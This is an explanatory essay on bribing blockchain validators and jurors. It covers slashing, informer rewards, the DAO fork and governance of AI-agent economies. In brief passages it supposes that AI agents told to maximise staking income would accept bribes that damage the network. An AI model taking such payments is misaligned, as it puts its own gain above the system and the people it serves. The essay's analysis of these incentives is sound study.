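Buterin also applied the idea to blockchains. At the time, Bitcoin miners earned 25 bitcoins for a block in the winning version of the record and nothing for a block in a losing one. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoins to everyone who worked on the attacker's version if that version lost. Every miner would then do better to join the attack, so it would succeed and the attacker would pay nothing. Buterin acknowledged that Bitcoin had survived despite this flaw, and suggested that enough miners might be altruistic to make an attacker doubt that the attack would succeed.

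### Removing a block from the record

Even after a penalty is in a block, D may be able to get the whole block discarded. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and one validator can propose a block in each slot. A committee of 1/32 of all validators then votes on which block is the latest. If the record splits, validators follow the branch with more votes.

Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, built a contract that buys these votes. The signatures that prove misconduct for slashing also let a bribed validator prove that it voted as agreed. Since an upgrade in May 2025, validators who vote for the same block all sign the same message, so a contract can check thousands of their signatures at once. An attack needs three slots:

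1. An honest validator publishes a block containing A's penalty. The briber pays voters to vote for the previous block, as if the new one had never arrived.
2. The briber publishes a rival block that also builds on the previous one, and pays voters to support it. Honest voters still support the block with the penalty.
3. The briber publishes another block on top of its rival. Ethereum gives a punctual new block a temporary bonus worth 40 percent of one committee's votes. If this makes the rival branch strong enough, all the validators switch to it.

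Let α be the briber's share of the total stake and β the share of the remaining validators that is rational, which here means willing to take a profitable bribe. The attack succeeds if

2(1 − α)(1 − β) ≤ 0.4 + α + (1 − α)β.

The left side counts the honest votes from two slots. The right side adds the bonus, the briber's own votes and the bribed votes from the second slot. The votes the briber buys in the first slot help neither branch, but the honest block loses their support. The condition holds when the briber and the bribed validators together have at least 53.3 percent of the votes. The table shows what this requires and how often, on average, a briber would get to propose two blocks in a row.

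| Briber's share of stake (α) | Rational share needed among the others (β) | Two blocks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | every 20 minutes |
| 20% | 42% | every 5 minutes |
| 30% | 33% | about every 2 minutes |

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues estimate that the bribe would be less than 0.09 ether (about 334 dollars) whenever the attack works. Setting up the contract, making one offer and collecting one payment would add about 9 dollars in fees. No bribed validator commits a slashable offence, because each casts only one vote at a time. An honest validator with a slow connection might vote the same way.

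The bribe is so low because it replaces only the reward for voting, which is tiny for each validator. The true figure could be twice as high, because the formula counts the voters in one slot and the attack bribes voters in two. The formula may also overestimate the bribe, because it replaces a validator's entire reward, and a vote for the wrong block in a short split can still earn about 74 percent of the maximum. In either case, the bribe stays below 700 dollars.

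More importantly, the estimate assigns no cost to the risk that the attack fails, to damage to a validator's reputation, or to a fall in the price of ether. It also takes the share of rational validators as given, although nobody knows how many would accept a bribe. Besides a few hundred dollars, D needs a large staker who happens to propose the two blocks after A's penalty, and such a company may have much more to lose than D can offer.

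Even a successful attack may only delay the penalty, because A can send its proof again. D benefits if, before the resent proof is processed, the deadline passes or the briber's blocks include a transaction that withdraws D's deposit.

### Paying validators to leave

A large staker can also increase its share by paying other validators to leave. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) describes a cruder method, in which an attacker drives validators out by reducing their income. The contract from Soóki-Tóth and colleagues instead pays each validator that proves it has left.

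The paper's example is Lido, a staking service that held 23.9 percent of the stake. Lido would need 317,982 other validators to leave before its share reached one third, which would let it halt the blockchain. The paper gives the total number of validators as 123,611, which can't be right because it is smaller than the number that would have to leave. A total of 1,123,611 reproduces the paper's results, so the printed figure is probably missing its first digit.

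About 805,600 validators would remain. Because Ethereum pays each validator more when there are fewer of them, a validator that stayed would earn about 1.48 ether a year. Over nine years, discounted at 8 percent a year, that income is worth 9.23 ether today. The bribe has to match that amount, which was about $41,000 in September 2025.

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues call the bribe per validator accessible to a motivated attacker, but the bribes would total about 2.9 million ether, or 13 billion dollars. They calculate that Lido would also need to gain more than 250,000 ether a year from an outside source to make the attack worthwhile. Lido could get the same one-third share by staking another 5.1 million ether, which it could later withdraw, whereas it couldn't recover the bribes. Validators could also take the bribe, leave and return under a new name, as cheats do when new names are easy to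 get. Paying them in instalments for staying away would make this less attractive, but the current contract doesn't do so.

The same team's last contract sells influence over the lottery that decides who proposes Ethereum's blocks. Each proposer contributes a random number by publishing its block, and can change the result by withholding the block. Someone who controls the last two slots before the draw can choose among four results and auction the choice. If a court drew its jurors from the same lottery, an owner with a quarter of the stake who could choose the best of four draws would raise its chance of a majority on a five-member jury from about 10 to 35 percent.

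### Why would a validator refuse?

An attack that damages a blockchain also damages the validators who helped, because they hold its currency. Bentham's Gaze gives this as one reason why people considered bribery impractical. But *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that the deterrent can be weak when there are many small miners, because each miner's decision hardly affects whether the attack succeeds and most of the damage falls on others.

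Suppose that each validator would lose 100 units if an attack succeeded, and that one validator's refusal reduces the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Refusing saves that validator 0.1 units on average, so it gains by accepting a bribe of 0.2. If 1,000 validators accept, they receive 200 units in total and lose 100,000. Refusing a bribe therefore contributes to a public good, and a validator that accepts is a defector. A large validator has more reason to refuse because it bears more of the damage, but concentrating stake creates other dangers.

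Validators that run on automatic software may be especially easy to bribe. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues gave their contracts a common format and expect profit-maximising validators to scan for offers and accept any that exceed a set threshold. An AI agent told to maximise its income from staking would have no reason to behave differently.

### Has anyone paid such a bribe?

None of these studies reports a real case of validators or jurors taking one of these bribes. Tsabary and colleagues found contracts on live networks that someone could have attacked cheaply. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues wrote working code and measured its fees, but they assumed how many validators would accept a bribe.

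However, people have openly discussed paying miners to influence a blockchain. In 2017, Bell's *Trustless Segwit activation bounty protocol (aka. bribing the miners)* proposed a contract through which supporters of a Bitcoin upgrade could reward miners for activating it, and get their money back if the miners didn't. Bentham's Gaze quotes the founder of a mining company who claimed to have $100 million ready to destroy a rival version of Bitcoin. McCorry and his co-authors suggested that many people might accept a bribe for a good purpose, such as recovering the 519,000 ether that a bug had locked in a widely used wallet.

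The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody pays bribes, because a bribed validator can look like an honest one. A validator that leaves out A's proof may have found a transaction with a higher fee, and one that votes for an old block may have a slow connection. The 2025 contracts would expose their users, since anyone can read the offers and payments on the blockchain. But Soóki-Tóth and colleagues point out that a future version could use cryptographic proofs to hide who took the money.

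## Can penalties and rewards stop bribery?

The obvious way to deter validators from taking bribes is to confiscate the deposit of any that do, as with D. A validator that risks a stake of 32 ether will not break the rules for a few dollars. But that stake is recorded on the blockchain that the bribed validators run, so they may be able to prevent their own punishment.

### What slashing needs

Bitcoin's users have a drastic way to punish a majority attacker. They can agree to change the calculation that mining requires, which would make every specialised mining machine worthless, including those of honest miners. Budish and colleagues call this "scorched earth" and ask when a blockchain can punish only the guilty. In their definition, attackers who create two conflicting records must always lose some of their stake, and honest participants must never lose any. This requires three things:

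1. **Proof of guilt.** The evidence must identify at least some of the attackers.
2. **Prompt notice.** Honest participants must all receive the proof before the attackers can withdraw their stake and sell it.
3. **Agreement on the penalty.** Honest participants must settle on one new record without the confiscated stake, even though the attackers are still taking part and were strong enough to split the old record.

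Whether a system can meet these requirements depends on how reliable its honest participants and its network are. In the table, "resources" means stake or computing power.

| Honest participants | Message delays | Punishing only the guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Some may be inactive | Known limit | Nobody can guarantee it against half of the resources |
| All stay active | No known limit | Nobody can guarantee it against a third |
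| All stay active | Known limit | Possible against less than two thirds of the stake |

### Why punishment can fail

If honest participants may go offline at any time, the system has to keep adding blocks even when half of the participants are offline. Suppose attackers with half of the resources disconnect from the others and privately build a record in which D withdraws its deposit, while the honest half records A's proof and D's penalty. The attackers then publish their version as if they had followed the rules all along and heard nothing from the others.

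A newcomer now sees two records, each from half of the participants, and cannot tell which half is lying. Any rule that punished the attackers would punish the honest half if the roles were reversed. This rules out targeted punishment in Bitcoin and similar systems where participants extend the longest record, even if they stake coins instead of mining.

Unlimited message delays cause a different problem. Suppose a network failure separates honest validators in Europe from those in Asia. Each group has a third of the stake, and attackers have the rest. The attackers can reach both groups and tell each that they have heard nothing from the other. With the attackers' votes, each group has the two thirds it needs to approve blocks, so both keep approving them and their records conflict.

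The attackers have signed contradictory votes, but no honest validator sees both sets until the connection returns. By then, the attackers have withdrawn their stake and sold it. Even a penalty that also hurt honest validators would come too late.

### How punishment can succeed

Budish and colleagues also design a system that works if honest validators stay active and can always reach one another within a known time, which might be a day or a week if the network fails and they have to use other channels. The system normally adds blocks at network speed, and only withdrawals and recovery from an attack are slow. Suppose attackers hold 60 percent of the stake and create two conflicting records.

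1. Each block needs approval from two thirds of the stake, so the attackers need some honest votes for both records. An extra round of voting ensures that the evidence then reaches every honest validator in time.
2. The evidence proves that validators with at least a third of the stake voted for both sides. They cannot withdraw yet, so the system can take that third.
3. The attackers still have 26.7 of the remaining 66.7 percentage points, or 40 percent, which is enough to block an ordinary two-thirds vote. The honest validators therefore switch to a slower procedure. They pass on every signed proposal and wait out the maximum delay in each round, so that they all end up with the same proposals. Honest validators, who now hold most of the stake, then sign a new starting point for the record.

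The attackers lose a little over half their stake. No system can guarantee a larger penalty, because an attacker needs to misuse only a third of the total stake to split the record.

If attackers hold two thirds or more of the stake, they can approve blocks without any honest votes. Designers can raise this limit by requiring more votes for each block. If a block needs 80 percent, the system can punish attackers who hold just under 80 percent of the stake, but anyone with a little over 20 percent can halt it by not voting.

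### Bribes that slashing does not reach

These results take the attackers' share of the stake as given, but a briber can increase that share. The two-thirds limit must therefore apply to the combined stake of the briber and everyone who would accept its offer. Budish and colleagues do not try to explain why the remaining validators are honest.

Their system also punishes validators only for signing conflicting records, because most other failures have innocent explanations. If D pays a validator to leave out A's proof, the validator signs nothing contradictory. To punish the omission, the software would need evidence that the validator had received A's proof in time. Other validators could provide it, but D could bribe them too. A bribed validator that votes once for an old block and a bribed juror who votes "innocent" would escape punishment for the same reason.

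### How far do penalties help where they apply?

Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, study bribes for signing two conflicting blocks, an offence for which validators can lose their staked funds. A "guided" bribe pays a validator who signs both blocks, whether or not the attack succeeds. An "effective" bribe pays only if the attack succeeds and the price of the blockchain's currency falls.

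For example, ten validators might each have a tenth of the stake and own coins worth 100 units. If four or more accept a bribe, the attack succeeds and the coins lose half their value. A briber offers each validator a guided bribe of 1 unit, and there is no slashing yet.

| Number of others who accept | What a validator gains by accepting |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −49 |
| 4 to 9 | 1 |

A validator loses by accepting a bribe only if its own vote decides the outcome. If all ten validators refuse, any one of them can gain by accepting, so universal honesty is not an equilibrium. There is an equilibrium where three accept and seven refuse, and the attack fails. But it is also an equilibrium for all ten to accept, in which case the briber pays 10 units and the validators lose 500 in coin value.

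A validator that is the only one to accept an effective bribe earns nothing, so no validator gains by accepting if all the others are honest. There is therefore an equilibrium in which all validators stay honest, but there is also one in which they all take the bribe. Karakostas and colleagues limit the briber's budget to a share of the value that the attack destroys, in this case a third. A briber with more money could compensate enough validators for their losses.

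Suppose each validator also locks up a deposit of 20 units, in the blockchain's own coins, and loses it for signing conflicting blocks. If the others are honest, a guided bribe of 1 unit is no longer worth taking. Karakostas and colleagues find that slashing can make honesty an equilibrium in this way. Dilution, which denies newly issued coins to validators that misbehave, can do the same. It avoids locking up money but also reduces the value of ordinary users' coins.

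However, universal bribery can remain an equilibrium too, and the briber can sustain it more cheaply if the attack does more damage. In the example, this happens because a successful attack also reduces the value of the deposits.

| Fall in price if the attack succeeds | Bribe needed if nobody else accepts | Bribe needed if everyone else accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 20 | over 20 |
| 50% | over 20 | over 10 |
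| 95% | over 20 | over 1 |

Slashing therefore works best when validators expect one another to be honest. A deposit in a currency that kept its value after an attack would be a stronger deterrent.

### Paying someone to inform

A system can also pay validators to expose a plot. The client in Dong and colleagues' paper made such an offer to two cloud companies, but the companies could have used their secret contract to fine the informer. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) analyses this competition between contracts that reward informing and contracts that punish it.

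Suppose five validators can each gain 6 units from a plot that needs all of them, and each has a deposit of just over 16. If exactly one of them anonymously submits proof of the plot, it collects all five deposits, about 80 units. If two or more do so, the contract destroys the deposits. Including the gain from the plot, a lone informer nets about 70 units, while the other four each lose about 10. At least one validator can therefore expect to lose from the plot, so it refuses to join.

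The plotters can respond with a contract of their own in two ways:

- **Enforce silence.** Each locks up about 64 units, and the contract destroys all of this money if anyone informs. An informer would gain 64 units by reporting and lose 64.
- **Share the reward.** One plotter informs and pays slightly more than 10 units to each of the other four, so nobody loses. It needs to lock up only a little more than 40 units to guarantee these payments.

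The reward therefore protects against plotters who can lock up at most 40 units each. In general, if n plotters each have a deposit that exceeds their gain from the plot by slightly more than γ, the scheme withstands secret deposits of up to

(n − 1) × γ.

With 1,000 plotters, an extra 1,000 dollars each protects against secret deposits of almost a million. But Kelkar and colleagues prove that no reward works against plotters who can lock up enough money, even if reports are anonymous and identify everyone involved. The plotters also have the advantage of writing their contract after seeing the official one.

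An exception arises when a permanent group of operators secretly serves a passing customer. The customer can wait until the operators return its secret deposit, then inform on them and claim a reward from the deposits they keep locked while they operate. To prevent this, the operators would have to hold the customer's deposit forever. If bribery left usable proof, D could likewise save its own deposit and later inform on the validators it had bribed.

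The scheme requires an estimate of what a plot is worth. If each validator gained 20 units instead of 6, it could lose its deposit of 16 and still profit. The scheme also requires proof of the plot. Conflicting signatures provide this, and some cryptographic systems ensure that when people misuse a shared secret, at least one of them has evidence of it. But a validator that omits a transaction creates no such evidence unless it signs an agreement with D.

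### Four other defences

**Higher rewards** are an expensive defence. The bribe for removing a block from Ethereum's record replaces the voters' rewards, so doubling the rewards would double the bribe. D would pay the larger bribe once, but the system would pay the larger rewards in every 12-second slot, about 2.6 million times a year. A higher block reward also gives a validator no reason to include A's proof, because the validator earns the same reward without it. The validator gains from including the proof only through the fee, which A has to pay.

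**Faster finality** protects a penalty once it is in the record. A block is final when replacing it would require slashable votes from at least a third of the stake. D's cheap attack worked on a block that was not yet final. If each block became final before the next one appeared, D would have to compensate validators for losing their stakes, not just their tiny voting rewards. Faster finality doesn't help if the bribed validators never include A's proof.

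**Longer withdrawal delays** give evidence of misconduct time to arrive before a validator withdraws its stake. Budish and colleagues show that if messages can take longer to arrive, either withdrawals or block approval must take longer too. If the network can fail for a week, a one-day withdrawal delay lets attackers withdraw before they can be punished. A departing validator loses little interest by waiting an extra week, but a longer delay is useless against conduct that the system cannot punish.

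**Secret voting** makes it harder for a briber to know whom to pay. UMA's sealed votes don't achieve this, because voters later reveal them and can then prove how they voted. Even if the votes stayed sealed, a juror could show D the key that opens its own vote. A stronger system would let jurors secretly replace their votes, so that D could never be sure which one counted. Someone would have to count the votes without revealing them. Jurors that are programs might still use remote attestation to prove to D which code had cast their votes.

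Secret voting would also prevent slashing, which depends on public signatures. Secrecy therefore suits juries better than validators, whose votes everyone needs to check. Even with secret votes, D could offer to pay all jurors if the verdict is "innocent". But a juror would then have a reason to lie only if its own vote might change the verdict.

### Profits outside the system

In *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, Ford and Böhme (2019) object more generally that rewards and penalties inside an open system cannot make honesty the most profitable choice, because an attacker can earn money elsewhere by breaking the system.

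Suppose an attacker would lose a stake of 1,000 coins, each worth 1 unit, to slashing. Before attacking, it borrows another 3,000 coins and sells them for 3,000 units. This is short selling, a bet that the price will fall. If the attack halves the price, the attacker buys 3,000 coins back for 1,500 units and returns them. It has gained 1,500 units from the bet and lost a stake that was worth 1,000. If slashing took 2,000 coins instead, the attacker could make a larger bet to cover the loss.

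The argument assumes that anyone can join without revealing who they are, that outsiders can raise as much money as the system is worth, and that the system would fail if participants did something its designers had assumed would be unprofitable. The attack doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the attacker knows that the system is more likely to fail than other traders believe.

Ford and Böhme call their argument a rough and informal sketch. The attacker must place a large bet against the currency without arousing suspicion, and needs people willing to take the other side. The currency's price must also fall, and Budish and colleagues note that there is little evidence that attacks lower prices much. If the price holds, the attacker earns nothing from short selling and loses the slashed coins at their full value. The objection is therefore strongest for a blockchain whose currency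 people can easily bet against and would quickly abandon after an attack.

There are three main replies:

- **Some participants are honest.** Ford and Böhme accept that a system can use rewards to attract participants who then mostly follow the rules. But this means relying on their honesty. Berger and colleagues' finding that few of Ethereum's block proposers use the default software for choosing transactions is a reason for caution, although the others are not necessarily dishonest.
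- **The operators are known.** Contracts and courts can impose damages larger than a stake, and police can arrest an attacker wherever it made its profit. Ford and Böhme accept this reply too, but such a system is no longer open to anonymous strangers. Someone also has to pay for the lawsuit or the police.
- **Users can reverse the attack.** They can agree to change the software so that it returns the stolen money, as most of Ethereum's users did after the theft from The DAO. This takes back what the attacker gained on the blockchain but not what it earned from short selling. If traders expect a quick reversal, however, the price may not fall far enough for the bet to pay.

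### Does the regress of punishing the punishers end?

The regress can end with the validators, but only if enough of them are honest for reasons other than the system's own payments. Budish and colleagues' design has no fine for an honest validator that fails to help with slashing. It assumes that validators with more than a third of the stake follow the rules, stay active and can reach one another in time.

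Other tasks need fewer honest validators. A single validator that ignores D's bribe may be enough to get A's proof into the record, provided that it creates a block before the deadline and the other validators don't discard that block.

An honest validator has to turn down D's bribe, though it doesn't have to spend its own money as A did when it fined D. In the attack that removes a block from Ethereum's record, the estimated bribe is only a few cents per validator, but a program designed only to maximize its own income would still take it.

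## Who may write, run and overrule the code?

Slashing works only if honest validators agree on which record is true. The people who run a blockchain can also agree to change its record, for example to return a deposit that a contract took by mistake. Whether they should is a question of legitimacy.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

An enforcer is legitimate in one sense if those subject to its rules accept them as binding and keep them even when they could get away with breaking them. It is legitimate in another sense if it has a right to rule, whether or not anyone accepts it. An enforcer can be accepted without having that right. For example, if A threatens D into signing a contract, D may keep its terms for years, although A had no right to impose them.

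The first sense can apply to AI agents if acceptance means behaviour, since an experimenter can measure whether agents keep a rule more often when they have voted for it. The second sense mainly concerns people. When a contract takes D's deposit, D's owner loses the money, and D's signature counts as the owner's consent only if the owner authorised it. People who never signed, such as a cartel's customers, may also have a claim.

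### The DAO

The DAO, the fund that an attacker robbed in 2016, let anyone contribute ether and vote on how to invest it. In May of that year, the computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer and two colleagues publicly warned people not to use it. In *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, Sirer (2026) recalls that members who wanted to withdraw their money had to create a "child" fund and sit through several waiting periods and votes. Three weeks after the warning, the attacker used the reentrancy flaw to take about $60 million. The attacker's wallet then held 5 percent of all ether, and another 10 percent was still at risk.

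Some users argued that the theft should stand. The members had accepted a program as their agreement, and the attacker had only made requests that the program allowed. On this view, known as "code is law", a blockchain that took money back once could do it again whenever enough people disliked a result. Others replied that the members had agreed to run an investment fund, not to let a stranger empty it. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* adds the practical argument that a loss of this size could have derailed a network that was not yet well established.

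Volunteers known as Robin Hood tried to steal the money back and partly succeeded, according to Fortune (2016). Developers then proposed a hard fork, a change of rules that takes effect only for those who install the new software. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. The developers of the main Ethereum software used an online poll to choose its default setting, and users could override the default. The fork worked like this:

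1. The developers listed the accounts of The DAO and its child funds.
2. At block 1,920,000, on 20 July 2016, the new software moved about 12 million ether from these funds to a recovery contract, without needing a signature from whoever controlled them.
3. Members could then exchange every 100 of their DAO tokens for 1 ether.

Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85 percent of miners had joined the new version. Those who refused kept the old one running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawals still stood. Six days later, in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) committed the Foundation's resources to the new version, citing the poll and the number of applications that had adopted it. Ethereum Classic still exists, but Sirer puts its market value at far less than 1 percent of Ethereum's.

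The same contract produced two results, and both versions of the blockchain followed their own rules correctly. The result that mattered in practice was the one on the version people used and valued. The blockchain's community had always been able to overrule the code if enough of its members wanted to. Those who thought the reversal illegitimate could stay with the old version, though most of the value moved to the new one. But a community is unlikely to organise a fork for an agent that loses a deposit of 7.5 units.

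### Smaller thefts and smaller groups

Communities have since stepped in over much smaller shares of a network's money, and sometimes a small group has made the decision.

| Network and date | Amount | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, July 2016 | 12 million ether | Miners and users, by choosing software |
| Sui, May 2025 | $162 million | Validators, voting by stake |
| Gnosis, December 2025 | $9.4 million | The network's operators |
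| Arbitrum, April 2026 | $71 million | Nine of twelve council members |
| Polygon, November 2026 | $6.5 million | Proposal for a fork |

On Sui, validators quickly froze most of the funds a thief had taken from the exchange Cetus. Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that validators with more than 90 percent of the stake then voted to return the frozen funds. According to Sui's *Cetus Incident Response Onchain Community Vote*, coin holders could take part by delegating their stake to a validator that shared their view.

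*Gnosis Chain Warns of Validator Penalty* (Barbosa, 2025) reports that Gnosis operators who did not install the new software could lose their rewards and, in extreme cases, part of their stake. It also quotes a commentator who asked, "Do we hard fork for every hack?" and wondered whether developers would become careless if they expected a rescue.

Mondaq's *DeFi Exploits, On-chain Interventions, And The Private Key* (2026) describes how, after thieves robbed a service called Kelp DAO, Arbitrum's Security Council moved about 30,766 ether without the thieves' keys. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) quotes a council member who said the group had debated the ethics and politics for "countless hours". Critics objected that a network is not decentralised if a council can freeze money on it.

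The Polygon case involved attempted bribery. After thefts from Polymarket and Binance in late October, the network's block producers refused to process transactions from the thieves' accounts. CoinGape's *Polygon Proposes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49M Stolen POL* (2026) reports that an attacker then offered a fee of about 219,450 POL, the network's currency, worth about $20,000, for a single transaction. The attacker reportedly also offered validators cash, but the stolen POL was still frozen when the article appeared. The block producers used the same power that D would pay validators to use against A's proof, but the two cases differ in who asks them to leave a transaction out and why.

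### Does it matter who chose the rule?

Experiments with people suggest that penalties can work better when those subject to them had a say. In 2010, the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman let players of a Prisoner's Dilemma vote on whether to fine a player who defected against a cooperator. A computer sometimes ignored the vote and decided at random. Players cooperated more under a fine they had chosen than under the same fine imposed by the computer. The difference remained among players who had voted the same way, so it was not just because cooperative people tend to vote for fines.

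In 2011, Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman reported a public goods game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 cooperatives. The farmers contributed more when they had elected the person who could fine them than when a lottery had chosen that person. The experiment tests the choice of enforcer, not of rule.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied groups that shared a resource. *AgentCity* reports that these groups achieved 37 percent of the possible gains when they could not communicate, and 97 to 100 percent when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own sanctions. These figures don't separate the effect of choosing the rules from that of talking or punishing. In 2016, Abatayo and Lynham compared groups that chose their harvesting rules with groups that were given identical ones. They found no difference unless the groups that chose could also talk.

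A comparable test on AI agents would give some groups a rule they had voted for and impose the same rule on others. Huang and colleagues let their agents negotiate contracts, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let theirs choose between groups with and without sanctions, but neither study imposed the same rules on other agents for comparison. *AgentCity* also describes a 2025 replication of Ostrom's experiments with language models. The replication shows the value of enforcement but not of choice, because the models achieved the best possible result with agreements plus sanctions but failed when they could only talk.

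*AgentCity* plans to measure an "endogenous compliance premium", the extra compliance that results when agents make their own rules. But it will compare agents bound by smart contracts with agents that only have instructions in their prompts. If the agents bound by contracts comply more, that may be because the code gives them less opportunity to disobey.

### Graduated sanctions

Ostrom also looked for features shared by communities that had long managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) lists eight, including penalties that fit the seriousness and context of an offence, and quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. A contract that takes a whole deposit after any conviction provides neither.

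Harré models a penalty that grows with an agent's record. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting saves a player one year in prison, and a player who defects serves an extra λk years, where k is the number of its past defections. Once

λk > 1,

defecting is worse than cooperating whatever the other player does. In the four-agent game, defecting gains 6 units, and the penalty might be 2.5 units for each past defection.

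| Past defections | Penalty | Net gain from defecting again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

Harré expects agents that plan ahead to avoid building up a record. But in this model, a bad record does not lower the payoff of an agent that stops defecting. If the other agents keep contributing, a far-sighted agent does best to defect three times, collect 10.5 units and then stop defecting. If it can open a new account, it can start again with a record of zero.

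When the contract makes mistakes, a record of convictions starts to hurt agents, including honest ones. If the contract wrongly convicts an honest agent in 10 percent of rounds, the agent has about 10 convictions after 100 rounds, and the penalty for the next one is 25 units. Harré suggests that penalties could fade over time but does not model this.

Suppose the contract counts only convictions from the previous ten rounds and, as before, catches 90 percent of defectors. An honest agent then loses 0.25 units per round on average, compared with 0.75 under a flat penalty of 7.5, while an agent that always defects loses about 20. Honest agents lose less because the contract leaves some defection profitable. An agent with a clean record gains 6 units by defecting once and adds only about 2 to its expected penalties over the next ten rounds.

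### Appeals

A rule can also need correcting even when nobody has broken it. Harré describes a scheduling program at Amazon that gave workers less than eight hours between shifts while technically complying with company policy. The workers had no say in its design and no quick way to challenge a schedule. He reports that protests followed and that the company eventually abandoned the system.

A fee can deter guilty agents from appealing without deterring innocent ones. Suppose a human arbitrator charges 5 units and is right 95 percent of the time. If an agent has lost a deposit of 7.5 units, it can expect to recover about 7.1 by appealing if it is innocent but less than 0.4 if it is guilty, so only an innocent agent would appeal. If the deposit were only 5 units, an innocent agent wouldn't appeal either. The contract also has to hold forfeited deposits until the time for appeals has passed,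 whereas the digital court burns its fines.

### Who makes the laws in an economy of agents?

In *AgentCity*, by Anbang Ruan and Xing Zhang of the NetX Foundation, agents write the rules for particular jobs, software carries them out, and people judge disputes. Every agent has a registered human owner, who bears its penalties.

A new rule needs five sponsors and goes through up to three rounds of debate. At least 60 percent of agents must then vote by ranking all the proposals, and the proposal that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins. Software checks that the winner stays within the budget, that agents have the skills it requires, that its tasks fit together, and that it respects the separation of powers. None of these checks would stop a majority from passing a rule unfair to a minority.

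Each agent has one vote, whatever its reputation or stake. This prevents a rich agent from buying extra votes for itself, but its owner could get 100 votes by registering 100 agents and paying a stake for each.

People write the basic rules, including the minimum stakes and how agents earn a reputation, and agents cannot change them. The panel of human judges that applies these rules can freeze agents and order penalties. It can also rewrite the rules by amending the constitution, so the separation of powers is incomplete.

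Ruan and Zhang recommend seven judges and exclude anyone connected with an agent in the case. They calculate that bribing enough judges would cost 67 to 80 percent of the value at stake, and call such a bribe economically irrational. With seven judges, for example, each judge's stake equals a seventh of that value, and a briber would have to compensate five judges for losing their stakes, which comes to 71 percent. But a briber that could take the whole value would still make a profit. The bribe could also be much smaller, because confiscating a judge's stake takes five votes, and the two remaining honest judges could not do it alone. The design would then depend on a separate watchdog.

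The system pays for governors' rewards, insurance and transaction fees with money from confiscated stakes and a 2 percent fee on jobs. With the default settings, it takes in $51,000 a month and spends $98,700. Ruan and Zhang say that adjusting the settings restores the balance. If all the income came from fees, the fee would have to rise to about 3.9 percent to cover spending. Relying on confiscated stakes is riskier, because it could give judges a financial interest in convictions.

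There is no evidence yet that the design works. In the April 2026 version of *AgentCity*, the main experiment was still in progress. It compares four levels of governance among 200 agents, with ten runs of each, and replaces the human judges with a fixed decision rule. Pilot studies with five agents showed only that the set-up was workable. Ruan acknowledges that the companion working paper, which is built around the foundation's own token, does not explain when all participants would accept the decisions of its judicial body.

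### Who answers when an agent breaks an agreement?

Existing law lets programs make agreements for people. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model for American state laws, which covers contracts formed by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed the terms. A 2024 model law from the United Nations applies the same principle across borders.

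This doesn't settle who pays when an agent does something its owner never intended. The owner, the developer and the company behind the underlying model could each blame the others. In a podcast summarised in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), law professor Hoffman observes that courts have usually adapted old doctrines to new technology case by case. Whether this will be enough for AI agents is still unclear.

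A court also needs to know what the agents agreed. The Legal Context Protocol, which the arbitration association announced on 24 June 2026 with the firm Integra Ledger, is an open standard for recording this. If B's agent hires D's, it works as follows:

1. B's agent finds the terms, which can name the governing law and the way to settle disputes.
2. It computes a digital fingerprint of the terms and checks this against the one that D's side quoted.
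3. It pays, and the fingerprint goes into the record of the payment.
4. Each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either can recompute the fingerprint to prove which terms applied.

The association says that this does not make an agreement enforceable. The record proves what D promised, but not whether D's study was good, and B still has to pay for a lawsuit or arbitration. If the study cost 10 units, B may do better to accept the loss, and D then goes unpunished.

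Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* (2026) claims that none of more than twenty protocols for trade between agents addresses what happens when a transaction goes wrong. The claim comes from Legal Context Protocol's own promoters, and it is too broad if it includes escrow standards such as ERC-8183, which can refund a client when an evaluator rejects the work. But if the evaluator wrongly approves bad work, the client may still need to go to court.

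### A contract that nobody owns

Courts have less power over a contract that nobody controls. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pool many users' money to hide where each payment came from. In 2020, its developers gave up the power to change at least twenty of these contracts, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Two years later, the US Treasury banned Americans from using Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it, and six users sued.

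In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) ruled for a federal appeals court that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning a cryptocurrency mixer's smart contracts, which nobody can change. The law allows the government to block foreigners' property, and the court decided that these contracts are not property. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, explains that nobody can own such a contract or exclude anyone from using it. The sanctions had not even stopped hackers from withdrawing their money. The court also held that a smart contract of this kind is neither a contract in the legal sense, which requires at least two parties, nor a service, which requires human effort.

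The ruling interprets one sanctions law and does not protect everyone involved with such code from legal action. American prosecutors had already charged two of the developers with money laundering. Levin and colleagues add that contracts may still be sanctioned if someone can change them.

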